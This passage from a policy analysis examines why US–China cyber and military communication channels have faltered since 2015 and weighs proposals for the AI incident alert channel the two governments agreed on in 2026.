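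ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees American intelligence, gives the only published annual count of disclosed flaws that Zetter found. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. They had reviewed 29 for the first time and had kept the other ten secret in at least one earlier year. The office did not publish how many flaws agencies were still keeping secret. American officials used to say they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that rate held for the newly reviewed flaws, agencies kept about three others secret. But the process exempts flaws that agencies buy under non-disclosure agreements, and some that foreign governments supply, so the number kept secret could be much higher.

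Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* contrasts this process, which it describes as transparent by design, with China's state-controlled collection. That description overstates the transparency, because the public can't see the votes, risk assessments or stockpile. The important difference is how the two governments learn about flaws. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government before they are patched, while an American company that discovers a flaw in its own product has no general duty to tell Washington. The US process reviews flaws that government agencies and contractors find, buy or receive from partners.

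But the two systems may look much alike from Beijing. If the Chinese CERT told an American agency about an unpatched flaw, a board that includes the NSA and the CIA could decide what to do with it. A Chinese official would therefore have much the same reason as an American one to withhold such information.

### Laws that get in the way

Both countries also restrict other kinds of incident information. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which took effect on the same day as the vulnerability rules, forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without the Chinese authorities' approval. An American investigator who wants the records of a server in Shanghai therefore has to ask Beijing, even if the company that owns the server is willing to help. Chinese officials decide each request on the basis of treaties or of "equality and reciprocity", and they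 could reasonably ask how the United States handled China's last request.

American export controls on hacking tools do not prevent an American company from telling a Chinese software maker how hackers are breaking into its product. In March 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for some exports of hacking tools and related technology, with strict treatment for government buyers in countries such as China. But it exempted technology that people exchange to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an incident. Published information also generally falls outside the export rules.

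The Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations, causes more trouble. In May 2019 the department added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, so suppliers needed a licence to send it most technology covered by the export rules. That September the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended Huawei's membership because of those restrictions. FIRST is an international association in which CERTs and company security teams exchange information about flaws and attacks. Telephone networks in many countries depend on Huawei's equipment. The 2022 exemption would not by itself have solved this problem, because it applies to the controls on hacking tools, not to the Entity List.

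Blacklisting companies can also lead them to share less security information. According to Cary and Del Rosso, *Dragon Tails*, a 2022 Atlantic Council study, found that some foreign firms reported significantly fewer flaws after the United States added them to the Entity List. Washington meant to restrict what those firms could obtain, but it also lost some of the free security research they had been doing on others' products.

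### The cost of keeping quiet

Log4j is the best argument against keeping information about flaws within national borders. Chen, a Chinese engineer, reported the flaw privately to the American foundation that could fix it. An expert quoted by Asia Financial said this allowed a patch to be released several days before the flaw became public. The report protected servers in both countries, but the Chinese government punished Chen's employer for not reporting the flaw to it as well.

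Chinese researchers were a large source of such reports. They dominated Pwn2Own, an international contest with prize money for breaking into popular products, until Beijing stopped them from travelling to foreign contests in 2017. That year the head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 called software flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* argues that Chinese spying relies on a fairly small group of elite civilian hackers to find serious American weaknesses. If so, diverting even a few dozen people from repairing foreign products to supplying the state would matter.

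The effect may already be visible in industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations. The Chinese CERT's database published a few hundred flaws in these systems each year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022, after the new rules took effect. Cary and Del Rosso think manufacturers were not getting the reports, since the database should have published each flaw once the manufacturer had released a patch. One foreign manufacturer's experience is consistent with this, though it is weak evidence on its own. The company told them that reports from China had fallen sharply, and that it was reporting the flaws it found in its products to the Chinese ministry, as the rules required, but hearing nothing back about flaws that others had found.

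These examples are a better argument for telling the software's maker than for telling the rival government. Neither government can patch the other country's products, such as Windows or a Chinese router. Cary and Del Rosso similarly argue that CISA would gain nothing from a copy of every flaw that companies report to the Chinese ministry. They say CISA can't defend private networks, and that makers typically released patches within nine days in 2018 and 2019. A warning between governments is more useful when the maker is slow, or when hackers are already breaking in and defenders need to block them before a patch exists.

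Reporting a flaw to the manufacturer doesn't keep it from the rival government either. An American who finds a flaw in a Chinese-made router has to tell the company if he wants it fixed, and the company must then report it to a Chinese government ministry within two days.

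## Do US–China channels keep working when relations worsen?

The two governments built most of what the 2015 agreement promised. Ministers met three times in a little over a year, and officials rehearsed responding to an incident and opened a hotline. This cooperation stopped after one more meeting in 2017. The older military hotlines between Washington and Beijing have been little more reliable, since Chinese officials often decline to answer them in a crisis. Only a modest set of talks about ships and aircraft has restarted after each breakdown.

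### What the ministers built

China had already left a cyber working group in 2014 after the United States indicted five Chinese army officers, according to a Reuters report quoted in Beijing Review.

The first round of the new dialogue took place in Washington on 1 December 2015. Loretta Lynch, the US attorney general, and Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, met Guo Shengkun, the minister who ran China's police. They agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). Their public summary didn't specify how many days a reply should take. Two days later, the technical staff who handle incidents in each country held their own meeting.

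In April 2016, officials held a tabletop exercise, talking through hypothetical incidents to learn who on the other side would do what. The second round of the dialogue took place in Beijing in June. The Diplomat (2016) reported that Suzanne Spaulding, an undersecretary of homeland security, co-chaired it with Guo because the American cabinet members had stayed home after a mass shooting in Orlando. The two sides settled the hotline's scope and procedures and planned to test it before September. They also decided to exchange more malware samples, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016).

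The third round, in Washington on 7 December 2016, went furthest. The ministers welcomed the launch of the hotline. They proposed regularly sharing malicious internet addresses and malware samples with each other, and intended to report back on whether the information was useful. They also intended to give "timely assistance" with incidents affecting critical infrastructure, which the 2015 agreement had not mentioned. But nearly all the verbs in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) are "plan", "propose", "seek" and "intend". The ministers recommended meeting once a year, although the two presidents had promised two meetings a year. The third round took place more than fourteen months after that promise and six weeks before Obama left office.

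The competing explanations differ on this early period, and the ministers' summaries support the structural one. Even in their friendliest months, the two countries were still working out how to exchange malware samples. Much of their police cooperation concerned child abuse images, email fraud and online sales of drugs and guns, crimes in which neither state was a suspect. The June summary made trade secret theft a priority, but none of the three summaries describes a trade secret case that the two police forces solved together. Public summaries would omit secret tips, so the two countries may have shared more than the documents show.

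Cheng (2017), in *Prospects for U.S.-China Cybercrime Cooperation*, called progress "at best, incremental". Cheng had prosecuted cybercrime for the US government. One of Cheng's cases, which the FBI and the Chinese police worked on together, led to the arrest of a man who ran a hacking-for-hire website and had broken into 300 email accounts. In another case, a tip from the Chinese police helped convict a man in New York who ran 18 Chinese-language websites, some of which offered child pornography. According to Cheng, these efforts predated the dialogue or ran alongside it. The usual route for evidence, a legal assistance agreement between the two countries, was too slow when investigators had to preserve and trace data quickly.

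### One more meeting, then silence

In April 2017, Donald Trump and Xi replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. USITO's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue Held* called it a "continuation and expansion" of the old one. The new dialogue met once, on 4 October 2017, when both sides repeated the 2015 promises and said the documents from the earlier rounds "remain valid".

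They also changed the purpose of the hotline, which in 2015 had been for escalating disputes about unanswered requests. It was now for "urgent cybercrime and network protection issues" arising from significant incidents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*. On paper, this gave the two countries a way to warn each other about incidents, which the original agreement lacked.

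But cyber security had become one of four subjects in the dialogue, alongside deportations, drugs and fugitives. The two sides said they wanted progress on "all of the above matters" to make another meeting possible in 2018, so a dispute over deportation papers could hold up the cyber talks. The 2018 meeting never took place, and neither government announced that the dialogue was over.

Hacking was one reason for the breakdown. *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) describes a meeting of officials and scholars in November 2017 at which the American side mildly warned about "backsliding" on commercial espionage. The Chinese side didn't want to discuss military hacking at all. Segal thought they were still angry that the United States had indicted the officers three and a half years earlier. So each government's explanation fits some of the evidence.

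Neither explains why so many unrelated talks ended at about the same time. More than 90 links between the two countries went dormant during Trump's first term, according to a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited by Samaa TV. Broken promises about hacking can't have ended all of them. The cyber dialogue may have lapsed mainly because most dialogues between the two countries did.

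Neither government has publicly described a real incident in which it used the cyber hotline. According to the December 2016 summary, both sides decided to "continue to use" it, so officials had probably made at least the planned test call. In 2017 they promised to "make full use" of it, which suggests that they had not been using it much. They may have made a call without publicising it, but American officials have complained publicly about unanswered military calls and would have had as much reason to mention a cyber hotline that worked.

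The 2026 summits did not revive any of this. After the May summit in Beijing, Trump said that he had raised hacking and that Xi had responded by bringing up American attacks on China. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* quotes Trump telling reporters, "You know, what they do, we do too." Before Xi's September visit to Washington, Nikkei reported that the Americans planned to bring up cyberattacks directed by AI, according to *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026). The Associated Press's list of outcomes in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) included the AI incident channel, a planned memorandum on military crises and further work on trade, but no cyber dialogue.

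### Calls that nobody took

The cyber hotline was the latest of several lines between Washington and Beijing, which agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. To use the defence link, one side requests an encrypted call or video conference between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to reply. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes this as a requirement to give 48 hours' notice. But nothing in the agreement prevents officials from talking immediately, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), so when a call is late or never happens, someone has usually decided to delay or refuse it.

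The best-known American attempts to get through, by these lines and others, went as follows.

| Year | Event | What happened to the American call |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | NATO bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refused to speak to President Clinton for several days |
| 2001 | A US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
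| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | The phone rang unanswered, and officials spoke about 24 hours later |
| 2020 | Chinese commanders fear an American attack before the US election | The top American general got through and reassured his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Neither the US defence secretary nor the top general could reach his counterpart |
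| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused the call |

Most of these cases come from *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Karson and Koh say that calls on the presidential hotline in 1999 and 2001 went unanswered. The ambassador's call in 2001 was a separate attempt, so both accounts of that year may be right.

One success in six is a poor record, but it may make the lines look worse than they are. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) points out that most crisis communications are classified. Officials have a reason to tell reporters about calls that go unanswered, but may prefer to keep quiet about calls that calm things down.

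Routine calls kept the defence line open but did not make anyone more willing to use it for sensitive matters. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When an American called about anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and "nothing would happen".

### Why Beijing lets the phone ring

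American officials learned to value hotlines from the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times. Many Chinese strategists think a hotline may encourage American ships and aircraft to patrol close to China more often, because it makes the patrols safer by letting the Americans call to avoid a collision. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving seatbelts to speeding drivers. On this view, a code of conduct for close encounters is even worse, because it treats the patrols as legitimate and only regulates how ships and aircraft behave during them.

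This is a reasonable argument about patrols, because the United States chooses to make them and China wants them to stop. The argument is much weaker for a ransomware gang or a flaw in power-station software. A warning about either doesn't excuse anything the American government has done, and refusing the warning wouldn't make the gang behave better.

Beijing also suspends talks to show displeasure. In 2023 the Chinese defence ministry said it had refused the call about the balloon because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that China opened and closed vital channels to send political messages. He meant this as a criticism, but a Chinese diplomat could defend the practice. A government that cancels a meeting gives up little, hurts nobody and can easily reverse the decision, so it is a milder protest than sanctions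 or a naval exercise. Washington also suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* records, and in February 2023 it called off the secretary of state's visit to Beijing because of the balloon.

This kind of protest works best on the channels the other side values most. American officials often say they badly need to reach their Chinese counterparts in a crisis, and each such statement makes refusing the call a stronger signal. There is less reason to cancel a routine meeting that neither government cares much about.

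Chinese officials may sometimes stay silent because they lack the authority to answer, not because they mean to send a signal. Freeman and McFarland explain that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have decided what to say, which can take days. A junior officer who talks to a foreign government without permission risks being accused of foreign influence. Sedney's duty staff, who promised to check and never called back, seem more likely to have lacked authority than to have been making a point. One remedy, which Freeman and McFarland take from Ruhl, is a text-only line on which a junior official can acknowledge a message without replying to it. The line wouldn't help if China's leaders wanted to use the crisis to gain something, as some Chinese writing that Freeman and McFarland describe recommends.

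Beijing had a reason to take the 2020 call. Chinese commanders believed that an American attack might be coming, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, had information they badly wanted. Unofficial contacts had already carried their worries to the Pentagon. After the balloon came down, by contrast, China's defence minister had little to learn from a call and would probably have had to listen to a complaint. These two cases suggest that Chinese officials first ask what they would gain by answering, whereas American officials tend to judge the need for a hotline by how bad the crisis is.

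### The talks about ships and aircraft

Several proposals for US–China channels argue that narrow, routine ones last longer. Godek and Elmgren say in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, narrow in scope and useful to both. Their main example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which naval and air officers discuss how to avoid collisions.

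The agreement began as an American draft, which the Pentagon gave China's defence minister in 1996, according to Thayer (2012). The two governments signed it in January 1998. The text on the Federation of American Scientists website calls for an annual meeting of two or three days. The countries take turns as host, an admiral or general leads each delegation, and both sides must agree on the agenda. The officers go over recent encounters and discuss how to behave in future ones. After Chinese and American vessels confronted each other in 2009, the two sides agreed to hold a special session that July to discuss it, according to *China, U.S. to Discuss Recent Naval Confrontations* (Minnick, 2009).

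Politics has affected the talks. In December 2020 the American delegation dialled into a three-day video conference, but the Chinese officers never appeared. Admiral Phil Davidson, who led US forces in the region, called this "another example that China does not honor its agreements", as quoted by The Diplomat (2020). The Chinese navy blamed a dispute over the agenda. This is plausible, because both sides must agree on the agenda, which gives each a veto, but it doesn't explain why nobody told the Americans that the Chinese officers would not attend.

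U.S. and Chinese officers met in December 2021, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command called the talks a "guardrail". Beijing suspended them in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, about 28 months after the officers had last met, The Washington Times (2024) reported. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), the two sides most recently met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, where they reviewed how well they had followed their rules for encounters and discussed topics for 2027.

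The best example of a durable channel missed its annual meeting in three of the seven years from 2020 to 2026, so "sustained" overstates its record. Unlike the cyber dialogue, though, these talks have tended to resume after interruptions. They restarted in April 2024, when American officials were warning loudly about Volt Typhoon, so deep distrust over hacking did not prevent the two rivals from talking about another subject.

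Critics quoted by Nghien cuu Bien Dong, a Vietnamese site about the South China Sea, point out that the agreement is not binding and that either side can suspend it. A more serious doubt is whether the talks make anyone safer. The Pentagon accused Chinese pilots of many risky intercepts in the autumn of 2023, while the talks were suspended. The talks may have been restraining the pilots, or the dispute that stopped the talks may also have led the pilots to take more risks. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a Chinese military expert said that regular dialogue could reduce miscalculation but gave no example of it doing so.

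The talks also take up a near-collision only at the next scheduled meeting, which may be months away, so they can't serve as a crisis line. The militaries set up a separate working group on crisis communication for emergencies in 2020. The American readout in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) calls the group "annual", but Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that its meeting on 2 and 3 November 2026 was only its fourth.

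In September the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, says that by mid-November the talks were going slowly and that the obstacle this time was apparently disagreement inside the American administration.

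### Washington and Moscow

The United States set up a similar channel with Russia, which did carry a message in a crisis. In June 2013 Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three measures. Their national CERTs would exchange technical information about malware. The White House cyber coordinator would have a direct phone line to a senior official on Russia's Security Council. Each government could also send questions about a cyber incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices that had exchanged notices about missiles and arms treaties since the 1980s.

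The United States suspended the working group behind these measures in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. The link between the nuclear centres stayed open because both governments still needed it for their arms treaties. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about election hacking.

The warning reached Moscow, unlike the Pentagon's attempts to contact Beijing in 2022 and 2023. But it was an accusation, and Russia denied the hacking. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said in 2019 that Moscow had offered to publish the messages and that Washington had refused. Staff who worked on treaty notices every day could reliably deliver a difficult message, but they could not make the other government act on it.

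Five years later, Russia did act. After Putin and President Joe Biden met in Geneva in June 2021, their governments set up an expert group on ransomware, and the Americans passed on information about criminals in Russia. On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had raided 14 members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States. An American official said that one of those arrested was responsible for the attack that shut down a major US fuel pipeline in May 2021.

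These arrests resemble the ones China made just before Xi's 2015 visit. Russia and China each acted on an American list of suspects when they wanted something from Washington. At the time of the Russian arrests, Russia was massing troops around Ukraine, and it invaded less than six weeks later. The exchange on ransomware ended soon afterwards. Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the suspects, mainly of trafficking in stolen payment data, but did not try them for the attacks on American companies. The arrests show that a rival can use information about criminals when it wants to, but also that a channel may not last if it depends on the two leaders' current bargain.

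In May 2024 the United Nations opened a worldwide directory of contacts for cyber incidents, which gives countries without such a bargain a fallback. Each government can list a diplomat and a technical expert, and more than 100 governments have joined. The directory solves the smallest part of the problem, which is finding out whom to call. The UN sends test messages to check that the contacts respond, and has organised exercises for them. Only participating governments can see the entries, and they don't have to report how they use them, so the public record consists mostly of tests. Neither the United States nor China has described using the directory to tell the other about an incident.

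### What keeps a channel alive

The maritime talks and the link between the nuclear centres lasted better than the cyber hotline, more because of who runs them and what they are used to communicate than because of how narrow their purpose is. The hotline had one of the narrowest purposes of all the channels, yet it disappeared from public view within a year.

Both have their own written agreements, which set a schedule or list the notices to send, so officers can restart the maritime talks after a suspension without negotiating a new arrangement. The 2015 dialogue depended on cabinet ministers and on a promise between two presidents. When one president left office, his successor merged the dialogue into another one.

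Sharing the information also reveals little that the other side doesn't already know. When a Chinese fighter passes too close to an American aircraft, both crews see it and both militaries usually have a recording, so officers can argue about who was at fault without revealing an intelligence source. Missile launch notices also give away little, since the other side's satellites would probably detect the launch anyway. The maritime talks continue even though they are full of accusations, so they can't depend on avoiding blame. Sharing most cyber incident information would reveal more, because the fact that somebody has noticed the intrusion is often secret.

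Low expectations also seem to help channels survive. Freeman and McFarland recall that American and Chinese diplomats held regular talks from the 1950s until 1971, although their governments did not recognise each other and Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons. The two sides may have done little more than trade accusations. Because neither expected much from the talks, ending them would have been a weak protest.

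The most direct test of the structural explanation would be a count of the routine messages between the two national CERTs, but neither government publishes one. The maritime talks, a substitute from a different field, only partly support the explanation. Low-risk exchange survived years of hostility, but with gaps of up to 28 months. Attackers can now exploit a newly patched flaw within hours, so a cyber channel with gaps that long would not serve most of its purpose.

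## The 2026 AI incident channel and the arguments over it

Trump and Xi agreed to the AI incident channel at a summit in Washington in September 2026, a month after the American accusations about QTFY. It is meant to carry warnings, which the 2015 agreement did not require. So far the channel exists only as one sentence in each government's account of the summit, and neither government has explained what would count as an incident or who would answer.

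### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

An American AI model revived the idea. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their own systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point for US–China talks. The group with access started without any Chinese members, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request to join by July, when the group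 had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries.

After Trump visited Beijing in May, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks, Karson and Koh recall, but the discussions took about four months to start.

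On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject Beijing has most wanted to reopen. The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), had one line on AI and did not mention the proposal.

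Beijing accepted within a week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. In the White House version, the two countries "established" a dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". In the version from China's State Council, they agreed on establishing the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". In both texts, the two sides only "agreed to establish" the channel.

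The two texts also use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. This is mostly a matter of Trump's taste, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, so someone reading literally could think no "SI incident" had ever happened. An official deciding whether to send a warning would want a better definition than either text offers.

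Bessent gave a few more details in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, and he confirmed that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

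Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but doesn't define the phrase. China's official readout doesn't use the phrase or mention the channel. According to the readout, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump spoke of cooperating on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules the same day, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the word "guardrails".

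Bessent may have been describing one of them the next day, when he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise would be useful, but it is unrelated to sharing warnings about incidents.

On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the next round of the dialogue was still due that month. It is unclear whether officials met in the last week of November, or whether either government could yet send an alert if it wanted to.

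### What neither government has published

Right after the agreement, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two summit texts also set no deadline for a reply. The 2015 agreement had none either, but it named the ministries that would take part and the American officials who would lead.

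The few official descriptions don't make clear whose incidents the channel is for. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. On that reading, a government reports its own country's accidents, which is embarrassing but accuses nobody. The September proposal, however, covered any AI incident that amounted to a national security event. Under that wording, Washington could use the channel to complain that somebody was attacking American hospitals with a Chinese model, which Beijing would take as an accusation.

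This isn't a far-fetched case. In his remarks after Shenzhen, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

### The case for a dedicated channel

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published a provisional design for an incident channel after the May summit. By then the governments had agreed to hold an AI dialogue but not to set up such a channel. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This would include criminals stealing a leading model and spreading copies around the world, or a hijacked AI system attacking power grids in several countries, but not a model slowly getting worse at its job.

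Each government would send notices voluntarily and take on no enforceable commitments. Civilian agencies would run the channel, because Karson and Koh expect military bodies to break off contact sooner when relations worsen. Officials would exchange technical information between emergencies to keep the channel in use. The agreement would include renewal provisions, and the two sides could later add other countries or broaden its scope.

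A three-tier framework would govern when officials used the channel and how it worked in each case. Karson and Koh don't describe each tier in their preview of the research, but they say they draw on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. With a stolen model, for example, sharing information might mean telling the other side beforehand how thieves usually try to steal models. Reporting would mean telling it that a model had been stolen, and responding would be whatever the two governments did next. Karson and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like something a company has to do for its regulator. They would also write a standard form, so that officials didn't have to work out terms during an emergency, and they suggest borrowing from existing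 schemes such as the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents.

Officials could not use the channel to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy, and they would raise clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. The history of cyber incidents supports most of these limits.

But the last exclusion is hard to apply when it matters. If a model is stolen from a company's servers, nobody knows in the first hours whether criminals or a government took it. If an American official had to rule out the Ministry of State Security before warning Beijing, that would require attribution after all and could take weeks. Warning Beijing sooner might alert the thief that the theft had been discovered. The sensible rule is probably to accept any incident that is not *clearly* the work of a state, which is close to what Karson and Koh wrote, and to tolerate occasional mistakes, though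 that asks a lot of the official who has to approve the message.

Godek and Elmgren, also writing for IAPS, propose making notification part of a larger standing dialogue. Officials would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, establish procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include company representatives and both civilian and military cyber officials. The existing defence communication lines would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

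The IAPS proposals differ on whether to keep the military out. Including it would bring in the people who would have to deal with a runaway drone, but Beijing tends to cancel meetings with them. The larger design would also give officials more work to do between emergencies and more issues to disagree on.

In 2024, Ruhl had proposed a hotline for civilian and military AI, either a new line or an explicit agreement to use existing ones. In one of Ruhl's examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants China to know that whatever the drone is doing is unintended. China can already see the drone, so the message would reveal little and may prevent a fight. Ruhl modeled the proposal on a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. That agreement also covered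 planned missile launches, and Ruhl suggested that an AI version could cover major training runs and the deployment of new military systems. This would extend the proposal well beyond accidents, and neither government is likely to tell the other about an upcoming training run, since these are among a company's most valuable secrets.

Other supporters care more about regular contact than about the channel's exact design. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. ABC News reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, welcomed the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. He thought they might keep the relationship stable for longer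 than personal diplomacy between two leaders would.

### The case for comparing notes

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July, argued that the two governments should set a more modest goal. They proposed regular meetings where technical experts would describe how they test models for dangerous abilities and make them safer. The first topics would be AI help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. The experts would not negotiate, and chip controls, China's preference for releasing its models openly and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

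They take the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Each country would adopt a safety measure because it thought the measure wise, not because the other had promised to match it. Their example is from 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments already favoured that policy, so their diplomats only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

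MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, were replying to people who hoped for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the dialogue could produce a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought even that was too much to expect from the next phase of the dialogue.

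About ten weeks later the governments agreed to a crisis channel, though without any red lines, so this argument is now partly out of date. The Brookings and IAPS positions were never very different, either. MacCarthy and Schonander allowed that the two governments might commit to contacting each other between meetings if something urgent happened. But Karson and Koh would set up a way to send urgent alerts now, while MacCarthy and Schonander would first hold conversations that build some trust.

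However, the disclosure dilemma applies to comparing test methods as well as to sharing warnings. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a benchmark for deciding which models have advanced hacking abilities. According to Asia Society, the government classified the benchmark because it worried that publishing the threshold could reveal American cyber capabilities. American experts could therefore tell their Chinese counterparts that the United States worries about hacking by AI, but not how capable a model must be to cause concern.

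Asia Society suggests starting with biological and nuclear risks instead of cyber security, because neither government wants third parties to gain those abilities. China's alleged intrusions into American infrastructure also make cyber security especially sensitive. The suggestion seems diplomatically sound, but the talks would then start with the subject furthest from the incidents that prompted them, since Mythos alarmed people by finding software flaws.

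### Concessions, chips and other doubts

Outright opposition to the channel is hard to find in either country. Even McGuire, who wants tighter technology controls on China, says such controls would not rule out cooperation on AI safety. The doubts are about what each side will want in return.

Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. They answer that a government won't use a channel as leverage if it needs the channel itself, and they see signs that both governments now need one. The Trump administration tightened oversight of the most advanced models in response to Mythos, which also worried Chinese experts. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of technology slipping out of control.

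Washington kept chip controls out of the talks, and Beijing agreed to the channel anyway. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. Three days later Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. This is decent evidence that China did not demand concessions on chips in return for the channel. But the September summit also extended a trade truce and continued work on tariff cuts, so outsiders can't tell what else China may have given or received for it. The channel has no rules yet, so agreeing to it committed China to little, and China could still ask for something when the two sides try to make it work.

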